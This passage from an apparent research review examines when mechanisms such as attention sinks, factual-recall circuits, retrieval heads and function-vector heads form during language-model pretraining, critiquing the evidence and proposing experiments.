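The evidence that gates target sinks in particular is mixed. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, Kim and colleagues compared directions closely aligned with the sink to those that were not. After they put all the features on the same scale, the gate kept 74% of the variance in the aligned directions and 95% in the others. When they replaced each gate with its average across features, it kept 96% and 99%, so the gap depended on the gate treating features differently. But without rescaling, the gate kept only 4.7% of the energy in the aligned directions and 4.4% in the others. The gate mostly shrinks everything, with a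 smaller effect on sinks in particular.

The gate also weakens the gradients that reach the first token during training. Kim and colleagues held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed in the gated model and recalculated the first token's value gradient as if the gate were fully open. The actual gradient was far smaller in every layer, and the reduction closely followed the gate's values. This is consistent with the idea that sinks, large gradients and massive activations reinforce one another, but it does not show which came first, because the gate acts on both the head's output and the gradients from the start of training.

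### A known cause without a common date

Attention sinks come close to meeting the requirement for a mechanism. The account covers where the attention goes, why it goes there and what should make it stop, and the gating experiments confirm that last prediction. Its weakest part is the explanation of how sinks relate to massive activations.

The gating experiments also meet most of the requirement for a training-time intervention, since they prevent sinks from the start of training in models from more than one family. But a gate adds weights and changes how the whole model trains, so the experiments need a control, such as a gate that can vary only between 0.5 and 1. This gate would add the same number of weights without allowing it to switch a head off. If sinks still formed, that would indicate that the original gate prevents them through its ability to switch heads off.

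Attention sinks are harder to link to behaviour than induction heads are. An induction head gives the model an ability that researchers can test, while a sink mostly lets a head do nothing. Models that use a gate for this purpose instead predict text about as well. We should therefore not expect a jump in ability when sinks form, and their formation may not be visible in the loss curve.

Attention sinks do not form at the same point in training in every model. They appeared by 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia and, according to Xu's tables, after 52 billion in OLMo, at least eight times later. This difference is not surprising, because earlier experiments summarised by Kim and colleagues, including those of Gu and colleagues in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2025), found that sinks depend on the optimiser, the training text, the loss and the way attention weights are normalised.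 Anyone using sinks to test a method for finding training stages would have to date them separately in each model.

It is also unknown whether sinks form abruptly in any of these models, or how much when they form varies between seeds, since Xu had one run of each. Researchers could answer both questions without new training by using the PolyPythias runs, which include ten seeds at 410 million parameters, the size Kim and colleagues used. They could measure average attention to the first token at each checkpoint and test whether a smooth curve or a sudden change fits better.

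A forked run with gates could then show what determines when sinks form. Researchers would train a gated model until well after the point at which sinks form in an ordinary one, then hold all the gates fully open and continue training. They would need to rescale the heads' outputs at the switch to keep them from suddenly becoming many times larger. If sinks formed within a few hundred steps, the heads must already have needed a way to output almost nothing, and the usual timing would depend on when that need arises. If sinks took as long to form as they do from the start of training, the delay would come from building the sink itself, including whatever marks the first token.

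## Does factual recall switch on, or does it accumulate?

The evidence suggests that factual recall partly switches on and partly accumulates. In a small model trained on invented biographies, the attention patterns needed for recall develop while the model can still recall almost nothing about any individual, and the facts accumulate afterwards. In models trained on natural text, researchers have observed facts accumulating but have not observed the recall mechanism forming, partly because many of their measurements start too late in training.

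### How a model recalls a fact

On the usual account, a model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in the city of" with "Paris" in three steps.

1. **Gathering the subject.** "Tower" alone could belong to many buildings. Early attention heads bring the preceding tokens of the name to the position of "Tower", which then represents the whole name.
2. **Retrieving attributes.** The MLPs at that position add what the model has stored about the Eiffel Tower, such as its city, its country and its material.
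3. **Carrying the answer.** Later attention heads at the last position, "of", use the words "landmark in the city" to select the right attribute, and move it to where the model makes its prediction.

The second step treats an MLP as a kind of lookup table:

output = Σ f(kᵢ·x) · vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream, each kᵢ is a stored pattern, and vᵢ is what the MLP adds when x matches that pattern. The function f keeps the contribution of weak matches small. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) and *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) both summarise this account, which rests largely on earlier work by Kevin Meng, Mor Geva and their colleagues.

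Researchers disagree about the order of the last two steps. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The capital of France is". In a late layer, "France" became noticeable at the last position, and "Paris" overtook it one layer later. They concluded that attention heads carry the country to the last position and a later MLP converts it into the capital. One of the heads could also do part of the conversion, so a model may use both routes.

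Under both accounts, the last position has to attend to the subject. If this attention rises across checkpoints, researchers can infer that some recall mechanism is forming, but not which one.

### A plateau before the first facts

Zucchet and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and current city. No attribute could be worked out from another, except by chance.

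A typical sentence was "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The name and the type of attribute always came before the answer. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers trained the model on 20 of them and tested it on the other five, so it could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had seen.

A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still learn how often each answer occurs. With 200 equally likely universities, its lowest possible loss on a university is ln 200, or 5.3 nats. Averaged over all six attributes, the lowest possible loss is about 6.8 nats. The loss can fall below that only if the model has learned something about particular people.

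The loss fell quickly to this level and then stayed there, with accuracy close to zero. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to learn who had which attributes only after the plateau, and accuracy then rose gradually. The timing varied little across five seeds, and the same phases appeared with different batch sizes, learning rates and model sizes.

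The plateaus also appeared when Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent design, which carries a running summary of the text. So a plateau alone is not evidence that attention heads are forming a circuit.

#### Transplanted attention patterns

To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the checkpoints produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else, including its MLP weights.

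Attention patterns from later checkpoints of the reference model generally made the new model learn faster, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. The reference model's attention therefore became much more useful while the model's accuracy was flat.

The exceptions were the patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, which were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model was learning which answers suit a birthplace or a university, and it gave little attention to names when predicting an answer. Its attention to names then rose throughout the plateau.

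Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to the way corrections flow back through attention. Corrections reach the first token by the same route when sinks form. When the model gets "Shanghai" wrong, a name that received little attention gets little of the correction. If the name's share of attention rises from 5% to 60%, the correction reaching it along this route becomes 12 times as large, other things being equal. Before the rise, most of the correction goes to words that cannot identify the person.

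The first step of recall seems to develop sooner. In the first layer, attention from the last part of a name to the earlier parts emerged within a few hundred training steps. This early emergence may be specific to the task, because each person had a different set of training templates and the full name helped the model predict which one would come next.

#### How close this comes to a dated mechanism

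This is the closest anyone has come to establishing when a mechanism for factual recall forms. The researchers know what a model without individual knowledge should score, so they can see when it first does better. They can also show that attention changes before that point, and they can remove the delay by intervening during training.

The evidence does not yet verify a transition. The transplant experiment used only one seed and replaced the attention patterns of every head, so it does not isolate the heads that carry answers. The measurements of attention to names are correlational, as Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge, and do not capture what the heads do with the information. A stronger test would transplant only the attention from answer positions to names, then compare the effect with that of transplanting equally large changes elsewhere.

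The circuit itself did not clearly switch on either. Attention to names increased throughout the plateau, and knowledge grew gradually after it. The clearest break in the curve comes when the loss drops below the no-knowledge level. This is when useful learning about individuals starts, which may not be when the circuit began to form.

#### A second explanation of the plateau

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, explain the plateau by how often different words occur. In their simplified one-layer model, the score of an answer o is

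score(o) = Σ zₛ · yₒ,ₛ

where zₛ is the attention given to token s, and yₒ,ₛ is how strongly that token supports the answer. Template words appear in many people's biographies, so the model learns their associations first. It learns the associations of name tokens later, and accuracy stays flat until it has learned enough of them.

They found a similar plateau when they trained a model with Pythia's 160-million-parameter design on biographies of 100,000 invented people. This run was separate from EleutherAI's public one. During the plateau, the model's answers to each template were more concentrated than after training converged, as one would expect if it relied on the template and made little use of the name.

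This agrees with the early neglect of names that Zucchet and colleagues observed, but the two explanations differ on what happens next. In the one-layer model, a token's attention and its associations reinforce each other:

rate of zₛ = η · Σ gₒ · yₒ,ₛ

rate of yₒ,ₛ = η′ · gₒ · zₛ

Here gₒ is the remaining error on answer o, and η and η′ are learning rates. Attention to a name therefore grows along with what the model has stored about it. Zucchet and colleagues instead propose that the attention circuit forms first and most of the storage happens afterward. In their transplant experiments, attention patterns became more useful before the model could recall anything, which supports that order. However, small associations could still have been growing without improving the model's answers.

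Wang and colleagues also show why the held-out templates matter. With five biographies per person, their Pythia model predicted the first token of an answer correctly 95% of the time on both training and new biographies. With one biography per person, it scored 96% on training biographies and 15% on new ones. Both versions went through a plateau, so a model whose training accuracy has risen off a plateau may have memorised sentences instead of learning facts it can use.

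### Does the machinery serve every fact?

If the same circuit retrieves facts about many people, a model should not have to rebuild it for each new person. Zucchet and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they trained a model on a subset of people and added the others later, it ended up knowing more than when it trained on everyone from the start, especially when the full population was large. Learning about some people first apparently made it easier to learn about the rest.

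They also continued training a trained model on new people. It quickly lost much of what it knew about the original people, but its attention patterns barely changed. A small MLP with no attention layers reproduced this forgetting, so the damage was probably to the stored facts and not to the attention part of the circuit.

When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear much more often than others, the plateau became shorter, though too much imbalance caused overfitting. In the best setting, the frequency of the i-th most common person was proportional to i to the power of −0.6 to −0.8. With an exponent of −0.7, the most common person among 10,000 appears about 630 times as often as the rarest.

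Natural text also mentions a few countries, cities and public figures far more often than others, so a model could form a recall circuit from them long before it has seen most facts often enough to learn them. If the result carries over, researchers should look for the circuit early in pretraining, when overall factual accuracy is still low.

Work on continued pretraining gives a more complicated picture. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained existing GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi models on facts about fictional people. At each checkpoint, they identified the connections that mattered most for recall, and measured how evenly importance was spread among them:

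H = −Σ P(e) · ln P(e)

P(e) is connection e's share of the total importance. With four equally important connections, the entropy H is 1.39. If one connection has 70% of the importance and the other three have 10% each, H falls to 0.94.

H fell quickly and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the first period formation and the second optimisation. They place the change at epoch 7 in the smaller GPT-2, epoch 4 in the medium one, and epoch 1 in the other two models, where an epoch is one pass through the training text. During formation, the GPT-2 models developed more heads that carry information to the last position. The lower layers then improved their representations of the subjects. The biography experiment showed the same order, with retrieval first and storage later.

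They also took the set of connections found at one checkpoint and ran it with weights from other checkpoints. In the smaller GPT-2, performance stayed flat during formation whichever set they used. By the end, sets from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than sets from before it. The choice of connections mattered, but a curve that falls quickly and then levels off does not necessarily contain a sudden change. Detecting one would require tests between epochs.

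These models had already learned many facts before the experiment began, so factual recall cannot have first appeared in the formation phase. They may have been adapting an existing circuit to an unfamiliar style of text. That would also explain why their circuits changed but attention did not change in the biography model, where new people were described in the same kind of sentence as the old ones.

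### What happens in natural text

#### Many small gains

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts more closely. They resumed training from OLMo checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional subjects into the ordinary training text. In two versions of the experiment, they inserted each passage ten times, 100 steps apart, repeating it exactly in one version and paraphrasing it in the other. In a third version, they inserted each passage once.

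Each exposure raised the probability of the relevant answers, and part of the gain then faded. The loss of that gain followed roughly

change in retained share = −a · log(t₂/t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are numbers of steps since the peak after the last exposure. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. It means that each doubling of the time since the peak costs about the same share of the original gain.

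If a fact recurs often enough in the training data, the model can learn it faster than it forgets it. The fact's probability may then rise in many small steps until it exceeds that of the alternatives, and the model's answer switches from wrong to right. Chang and colleagues suggest that a fact whose mentions are too far apart may never reach that point, however long training continues.

The immediate gain per exposure was about the same at checkpoints from roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, but it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. If a recall circuit makes new facts easier to learn, it probably formed before the first of these checkpoints. The smaller model behaved less stably at its earliest checkpoint, which Chang and colleagues take as a hint that some earlier training may be necessary, though one unstable checkpoint is not enough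 to establish what that training provides.

#### Facts that come and go

Hakimi and colleagues tested 160 facts at 40 snapshots of a later release of OLMo-7B, starting earlier in training, at 20 billion tokens. Accuracy on the first token of the answer reached 80% at about 104 billion tokens for a group made up mostly of places, and at 293 billion for names of people. The correct name was often among the model's ten highest-ranked answers before it ranked first, so part of the later rise came from reordering answers that already ranked highly.

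They also traced which components contributed to each answer. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and many heads changed roles. Heads tied to particular answers changed the most. The overlap in this group was 20% between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model, but those two checkpoints are almost 1.9 trillion tokens apart, so the low overlap does not show rapid turnover.

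The MLPs looked more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as one component, so thousands of neurons inside it could have changed roles without changing its label. Their tracing method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, but they did not remove components to see whether recall failed. The steady rise in active heads is therefore weak evidence about when the circuit formed.

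Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) provide a better record of a model's training data in *LMEnt*. They trained models on Wikipedia and labelled its mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect ones such as "the team". Researchers can use the labels to count how often a subject and an answer appeared together in the training data before a given checkpoint.

One study recorded which facts its largest model had gained or lost every 20,000 steps. The model learned some facts in the first interval and continued to learn and forget facts throughout training. It was more likely to learn frequent facts, but it also forgot some whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times in an interval. Learning about religions peaked between steps 60,000 and 80,000, and learning about countries peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

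These counts fit accumulation with many reversals. They do not rule out an early jump, since 20,000 steps is a wide gap at the start of training. A fact also counts as learned if the model answers at least one question about it correctly, so a small change in probability can make a fact seem to appear or vanish.

#### Late gains and memorised text

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, report a later rise in Pythia's factual recall. They measured how many directions a model's internal activity substantially uses. This number first collapsed, then rose, then fell again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mainly during the final fall. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the rise and the final fall.

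The recall circuit may have formed before the late gain on TriviaQA. A model with a working circuit would still need time to store enough facts to do well. The same gradual gain in knowledge could also show up later on TriviaQA than on SciQ, because a model must produce an answer for TriviaQA but only choose one for SciQ. Li and colleagues did not trace a recall circuit.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines memorised passages instead of facts. It counts a passage as memorised if a Pythia model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. The paper describes two transitions, around step 5,000 (10 billion tokens) and step 20,000 (42 billion). After the second, training mostly refined and maintained existing memories.

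They also report that a shared mechanism for memorisation forms in a first-layer attention head within the first 10,000 steps. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single head stopped them from reciting the memorised passages. This resembles a shared circuit for factual recall, but reciting a passage does not require a model to answer a reworded question about it. The step counts are also approximate, as the paper gives both around 10,000 and around 5,000 for when the model's grammatical ability first levels off.

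### One circuit and many arrival times

A shared circuit could form quickly even if factual accuracy rises slowly. Suppose a model needs ten exposures to learn a fact, and the interval between exposures varies across facts from 10 to 10,000 steps, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A third of facts then recur every 10 to 100 steps, a third every 100 to 1,000, and a third every 1,000 to 10,000.

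The table shows the share of facts a model would know in each of two hypothetical runs. In the first, the recall circuit appears at step 5,000, and only exposures to a fact after that step help the model learn it. In the second, facts need no shared circuit, and every exposure helps from the start.

| Step | Circuit appears at step 5,000 | No shared circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 33% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 53% |
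| 6,000 | 33% | 59% |
| 15,000 | 67% | 73% |
| 25,000 | 77% | 80% |
| 55,000 | 90% | 91% |

From step 15,000 onward, the two curves are hard to tell apart. Both rise smoothly because different facts reach their tenth exposure at different times. A researcher who began measuring then would see only accumulation, even if the circuit had appeared in a single step.

The early part of the table is more informative. With a shared circuit, the model cannot recall even the most frequent facts until the circuit forms, and then it becomes able to recall many of them at nearly the same time. This change would be more gradual if the circuit formed over several thousand steps. Testing only rare facts would also miss it, because the model would learn to recall those late in either run.

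This makes the reconciling argument plausible, but the evidence does not yet establish either half for natural text. The biography experiment suggests that the attention part of the circuit develops gradually. Training on natural text may also produce several circuits. Lv and colleagues found that one important head in GPT-2 was active mainly on prompts about countries, while another worked across many tasks. Facts about capitals, employers and religions could therefore share some components but become easy to learn at different times.

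### How to find the circuit in a natural run

Accuracy on facts already in the training data is a poor guide to when the recall circuit forms, because it also depends on how often each fact has appeared. A better measure is how much a model learns from seeing a new fact. Researchers could apply the method of Chang and colleagues to much earlier checkpoints, adding the same fictional passages to the training data at each one and then testing the facts in new wording.

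If a shared circuit forms abruptly, the gain per exposure should be small before it forms, rise sharply, and then level off. If facts accumulate without such a circuit, they should show no shared jump in gain. Every run would need the same learning rate and the same ordinary text between exposures. The test prompts should not contain the answers, because induction heads could copy them.

The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained are well suited to this. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 33 million tokens, and the labels can be used to control for earlier mentions of related subjects. The public OLMo-7B series could be used to test a larger model. According to Hakimi and colleagues, its developers saved weights every 500 steps early in training, which would provide nine checkpoints before the first one used in the Hakimi study.

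After finding a jump, researchers would need to identify the heads that carry answers from the subject to the last position. Removing those heads as a group, with the usual random controls, should reduce recall across many kinds of fact after the jump but not before it. Patching in the subject's representation from another prompt could show whether the heads carry a retrieved attribute or the subject itself.

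The decisive experiment would train two runs from a checkpoint before the jump. One would limit the attention that later layers give to names of people, places and organisations, and then lift the limit. The control would do the same for equally common words that are not names. If the first run delayed the learning of every kind of new fact by a similar number of steps, and the control did not, the facts would probably depend on a shared circuit. If only facts about places were delayed, there would be more than one circuit, and researchers would need to date each one separately.

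As with the other candidates, researchers would have to repeat the runs with several seeds and test whether the jump is abrupt. They should also choose the fictional facts and the scoring method in advance, because a model learns thousands of facts throughout pretraining and they could easily find a group that it happened to learn at about the same time.

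## Do retrieval heads and function-vector heads appear suddenly late in training?

The best evidence so far of a sudden change late in pretraining is a jump in the number of retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B at about 2 trillion tokens. But this evidence comes from one run, and the counts during training don't match the count in the finished model. Function-vector heads also appear after induction heads, but their scores rise gradually over most of training.

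### What a retrieval head does

A retrieval head copies a needed item from far back in a long text. To find these heads, researchers hide a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that only the needle answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) credited a head with copying a needle token if the head's largest attention weight fell on that token as the model wrote it.

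retrieval score = (needle tokens credited to the head) / (all needle tokens)

A head counted as a retrieval head if this score, averaged over about 600 tests per model, reached 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads in each model qualified. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's result on the test to below 50%, while removing 50 random heads lowered it much less.

Unlike an induction head, a retrieval head has to find what a question asks for even if the current token has no earlier copy. In practice, ordinary induction can also raise a head's retrieval score. If the needle contains "Dolores Park" and the model has just written "Dolores", an induction head will attend to "Park" in the needle and be counted as retrieving it. *HeadMem* (2026) used a different retrieval score and found that the retrieval heads in a Llama model had an average induction score of 0.195, against 0.023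 for the other heads. Across all heads, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 in Llama and 0.45 in a Mistral model.

A late rise in retrieval heads is therefore interesting only if it reflects something other than induction, which language models learn much earlier.

### The jump in OLMo 2 7B

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted retrieval heads at 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion tokens. The needle was a sentence giving a secret passphrase of five random characters. To save computation, Bayram examined attention only at the position where the answer begins, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight there fell on the needle in more than 10% of tests.

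The count stayed at about 100 for roughly the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. Bayram dates the rise by its midpoint crossing, at step 480,000 (2,014 billion tokens). The checkpoints are 20,000 steps, or 84 billion tokens, apart. That gap is only 2% of the run, but about 40 times as much text as Pythia 1B needed to form its first strong induction head.

### How the finished model retrieves

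Bayram also tested the released model with its retrieval heads removed. The intact model found the passphrase every time in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. It never found the passphrase without its 87 retrieval heads, but removing 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 58%, while removing random heads again had no effect.

A further experiment examined which parts of the heads' queries and keys matter. In OLMo 2 7B, rotary embeddings split each query and key into 64 pairs of numbers, and pair i (counting from 0) turns by

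500,000^(−i/64) radians per token

The fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, while the eight slowest pairs turn by less than 2.5 degrees over 4,096 tokens. Chiang and Yogatama had argued in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that models may be unable to use numbers that rotate through a wide range of angles. Bayram set some of the numbers to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads and measured how often the model still found the passphrase.

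| Numbers set to zero, out of 128 | Slowest-rotating | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Setting the 16 slowest numbers to zero in other heads from the same layers did no harm. Bayram concludes that the slow pairs carry long-range position, but pairs that barely rotate over the whole text carry little information about position within it. They may instead let a head match a question to its answer at any distance.

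These are good tests of how retrieval works in the finished model, but Bayram did not repeat them at earlier checkpoints, so they do not show how retrieval developed.

### Why the count is hard to trust

The number of retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B differs greatly between the training run and the finished model.

| Where Bayram counted | Retrieval heads | Share of all 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints up to about 2 trillion tokens | About 100 | 10% |
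| Most later checkpoints | 300 to 449 | 29% to 44% |
| Step 700,000 (2.9 trillion tokens) | 112 | 11% |
| Released model, several analyses | 81 to 95 | 8% to 9% |

The paper does not explain this mismatch. Bayram notes that the count depends on the threshold and the length of the test texts, and a table lists the settings for each count but leaves out the training run. The test texts may have been different, or there may have been a software error. The 45 checkpoints also all come from the first stage of pretraining, and the released model's later training could have changed the heads. Running the same test on the last checkpoint and the released model would narrow down the possible causes.

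The dip at step 700,000 is also suspicious, though Bayram treats it as a brief disturbance that the midpoint method correctly ignores. If 200 or more new retrieval heads had formed, it would be strange for them to disappear and return within 40,000 steps.

The scoring method could produce both the jump and the dip. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the first token and 28% to the needle in every test. Its score is 0, because its largest weight never falls on the needle. If the two percentages swap, its score becomes 1. Wu and colleagues observed that retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token when a model invents an answer, so the two positions compete for attention. A slight shift in many heads could therefore add hundreds of retrieval heads. Bayram also recorded each head's total attention to the needle, which would change very little in this example. Plotting that total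 over training would be an easy way to test this explanation.

Different detectors also select different heads. Bayram compared the quick score with a stricter one based on attention while the model writes out the answer. In OLMo 2 7B, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, and 47% of the heads on either list were on both. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% were on both. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the set of heads doing retrieval changes from one generated token to the next, so a test at a single position will miss some of them. Nobody has checked whether the jump appears with the stricter score.

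Even if the jump is real, it may not mark the start of retrieval. The model already had about 100 retrieval heads at the earliest checkpoint, more than the 87 that the finished model depends on. Bayram concludes that retrieval forms "late and abruptly", but does not report how well the model found the passphrase during training. If the model was already accurate before 2 trillion tokens, the extra heads did not give it a new ability.

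### Earlier retrieval heads in other models

Other models have retrieval heads much earlier. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained 0.6-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in passages of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion more in passages of 262,144. The table gives the average number of retrieval heads over three runs of each design, counted using the score of Wu and colleagues.

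| Size of each head | After ordinary pretraining | After long-text training | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 512 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Most of the retrieval heads had thus formed within the first 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of the way to the OLMo date, and almost all of them remained retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues found that models with extended context used mostly the same retrieval heads as the short-context models they came from. These results are consistent with the roughly 100 heads that OLMo 2 7B had early on, but they do not rule out a second, later increase.

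A later increase can also be gradual. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model, on 200 billion more tokens to extend its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The number of retrieval heads and their average score both rose during training. The model was close to perfect on the pass-or-fail needle test after 20 billion tokens, but the probability it gave to the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion. Anyone who repeats Bayram's measurements should therefore measure the probability the model gives to the passphrase as well as whether it gets the passphrase right.

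### Function-vector heads

A function-vector head carries a representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. In "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the task is to give the opposite, and the answer is "small". An induction head can't supply this answer, because "small" doesn't appear in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that these representations refer to whole functions, and that a fixed shift in word meaning can't fully explain their effect.

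Yin and Steinhardt measured this role by averaging a head's output over correct prompts for a task, then inserting that average into prompts with shuffled answers.

function-vector score = P(correct answer, with the average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it)

If a shuffled prompt gives "small" a probability of 5% and the inserted output raises it to 12%, the function-vector score is 0.07. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over many tasks and compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% by induction score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

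This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, the models became worse at learning tasks from examples. But when they removed induction heads and kept the top function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of harm. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, however, depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt ran all of these ablations on fully trained models.

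### Slow growth in Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt scored attention heads in seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each to find when induction heads and function-vector heads form. The average induction score of the top heads rose sharply near step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens) and kept rising until training ended at step 143,000. That rise spans almost 90% of the run, so it is too slow to count as a transition.

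Eight checkpoints are too few to date the start closely. A quick change in a single head could also fall between them, though the curves for individual heads look gradual too. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) also found that function-vector heads emerge after induction heads, using new models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. They reproduced the main ablation results as well, so neither finding seems specific to Pythia.

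Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help a head later develop the more useful ability to represent a task. They acknowledge that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which this hypothesis does not explain.

Another possibility is that these heads perform both functions at once, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads without any induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them still did considerable harm.

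The model that Şahin and colleagues trained without the copying signal had only one strong induction head, but it still learned tasks from examples. This counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea, since the ability doesn't seem to require many induction heads. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether function-vector heads provided the ability.

Kapl and colleagues have data for a more direct check, from a model that starts with four layers and grows by copying layers during training. Six of its twelve strongest function-vector heads descend from two early heads. If those two heads began as strong induction heads, that would support the stepping-stone account. A proper test would still need to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads form later or not at all.

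It is also unclear why the models improved before step 16,000. Their accuracy at learning from examples began to rise when induction heads formed, well before function-vector scores rose. Induction heads may have caused the early improvement, or function-vector heads may have contributed while their scores were still low. Removing each group of heads at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 could distinguish these explanations.

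### The order of abilities in OLMo 2

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied a simpler task, in which a model labels sentences with invented words. A prompt might label sentences about food as "foo" and favourable reviews as "bar", then end with a new sentence about food.

In fully trained models from three families, some heads store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these as induction heads that match a class instead of a token. If no label in the prompt repeats, the heads attend mainly to the first token, and the model tends not to output a label.

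They then tested six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B for three abilities.

| Ability | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that repeats | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Choosing a label by class when none repeats | Not by 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the abilities develop in this order, as one would expect if each depends on the one before. But the three don't appear at separate times in either model. Only the 1B model shows copying before withholding, and only the 7B model learns to choose by class.

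The evidence for choosing by class is also weak. Gao and Gao used 30 prompts per checkpoint, and the 7B model was right on 67% of them at 630 billion tokens. If guessing is right half the time, a model that guessed would score at least that high in about 5% of such tests. Several hundred prompts per checkpoint would show much more reliably when the model starts choosing by class.

Withholding in the 1B model is a better candidate for an abrupt change. The share of prompts that still received a label fell from 60% to 13% between two consecutive measurements, and the small number of prompts can't explain a drop that large. But those measurements are 524 billion tokens apart, which is 13% of the run, so the change could have been gradual.

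Gao and Gao also trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task. These models learned it abruptly, at some point between 8,000 and 30,000 steps. They learned to withhold only when choosing a label by class was a mistake in the training data if no label had repeated. Under those conditions, four of five seeds learned the task, and all four learned to withhold. The point at which a large model learns to withhold may therefore depend on how often the same choice is a mistake in its training text.

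The OLMo 2 7B results are also relevant to the jump that Bayram reports in the same model. Gao and Gao measured how much higher the log-probability of the correct label was than that of the alternative when no label repeated. The difference was 0.86 nats at 630 billion tokens and 0.72 at 3.9 trillion. The model had this form of retrieval well before the jump and was no better at it by the end of the run. Their prompts are only a few dozen tokens long, though, so the extra retrieval heads might help only with longer texts.

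Ai2 saved OLMo 2 checkpoints more often than Bayram sampled them, so there should be many more around step 480,000. At each checkpoint, researchers could place the same passphrase 50, 500 and 4,000 tokens back and measure the probability the model gives it before and after removing the current retrieval heads. If the probability rose only at the longer distances, and removing the newly added heads reversed the rise, the jump would be a real change in long-range retrieval. If the probability stayed the same at every distance while the number of retrieval heads tripled, the scoring method would be the more likely cause of the jump.
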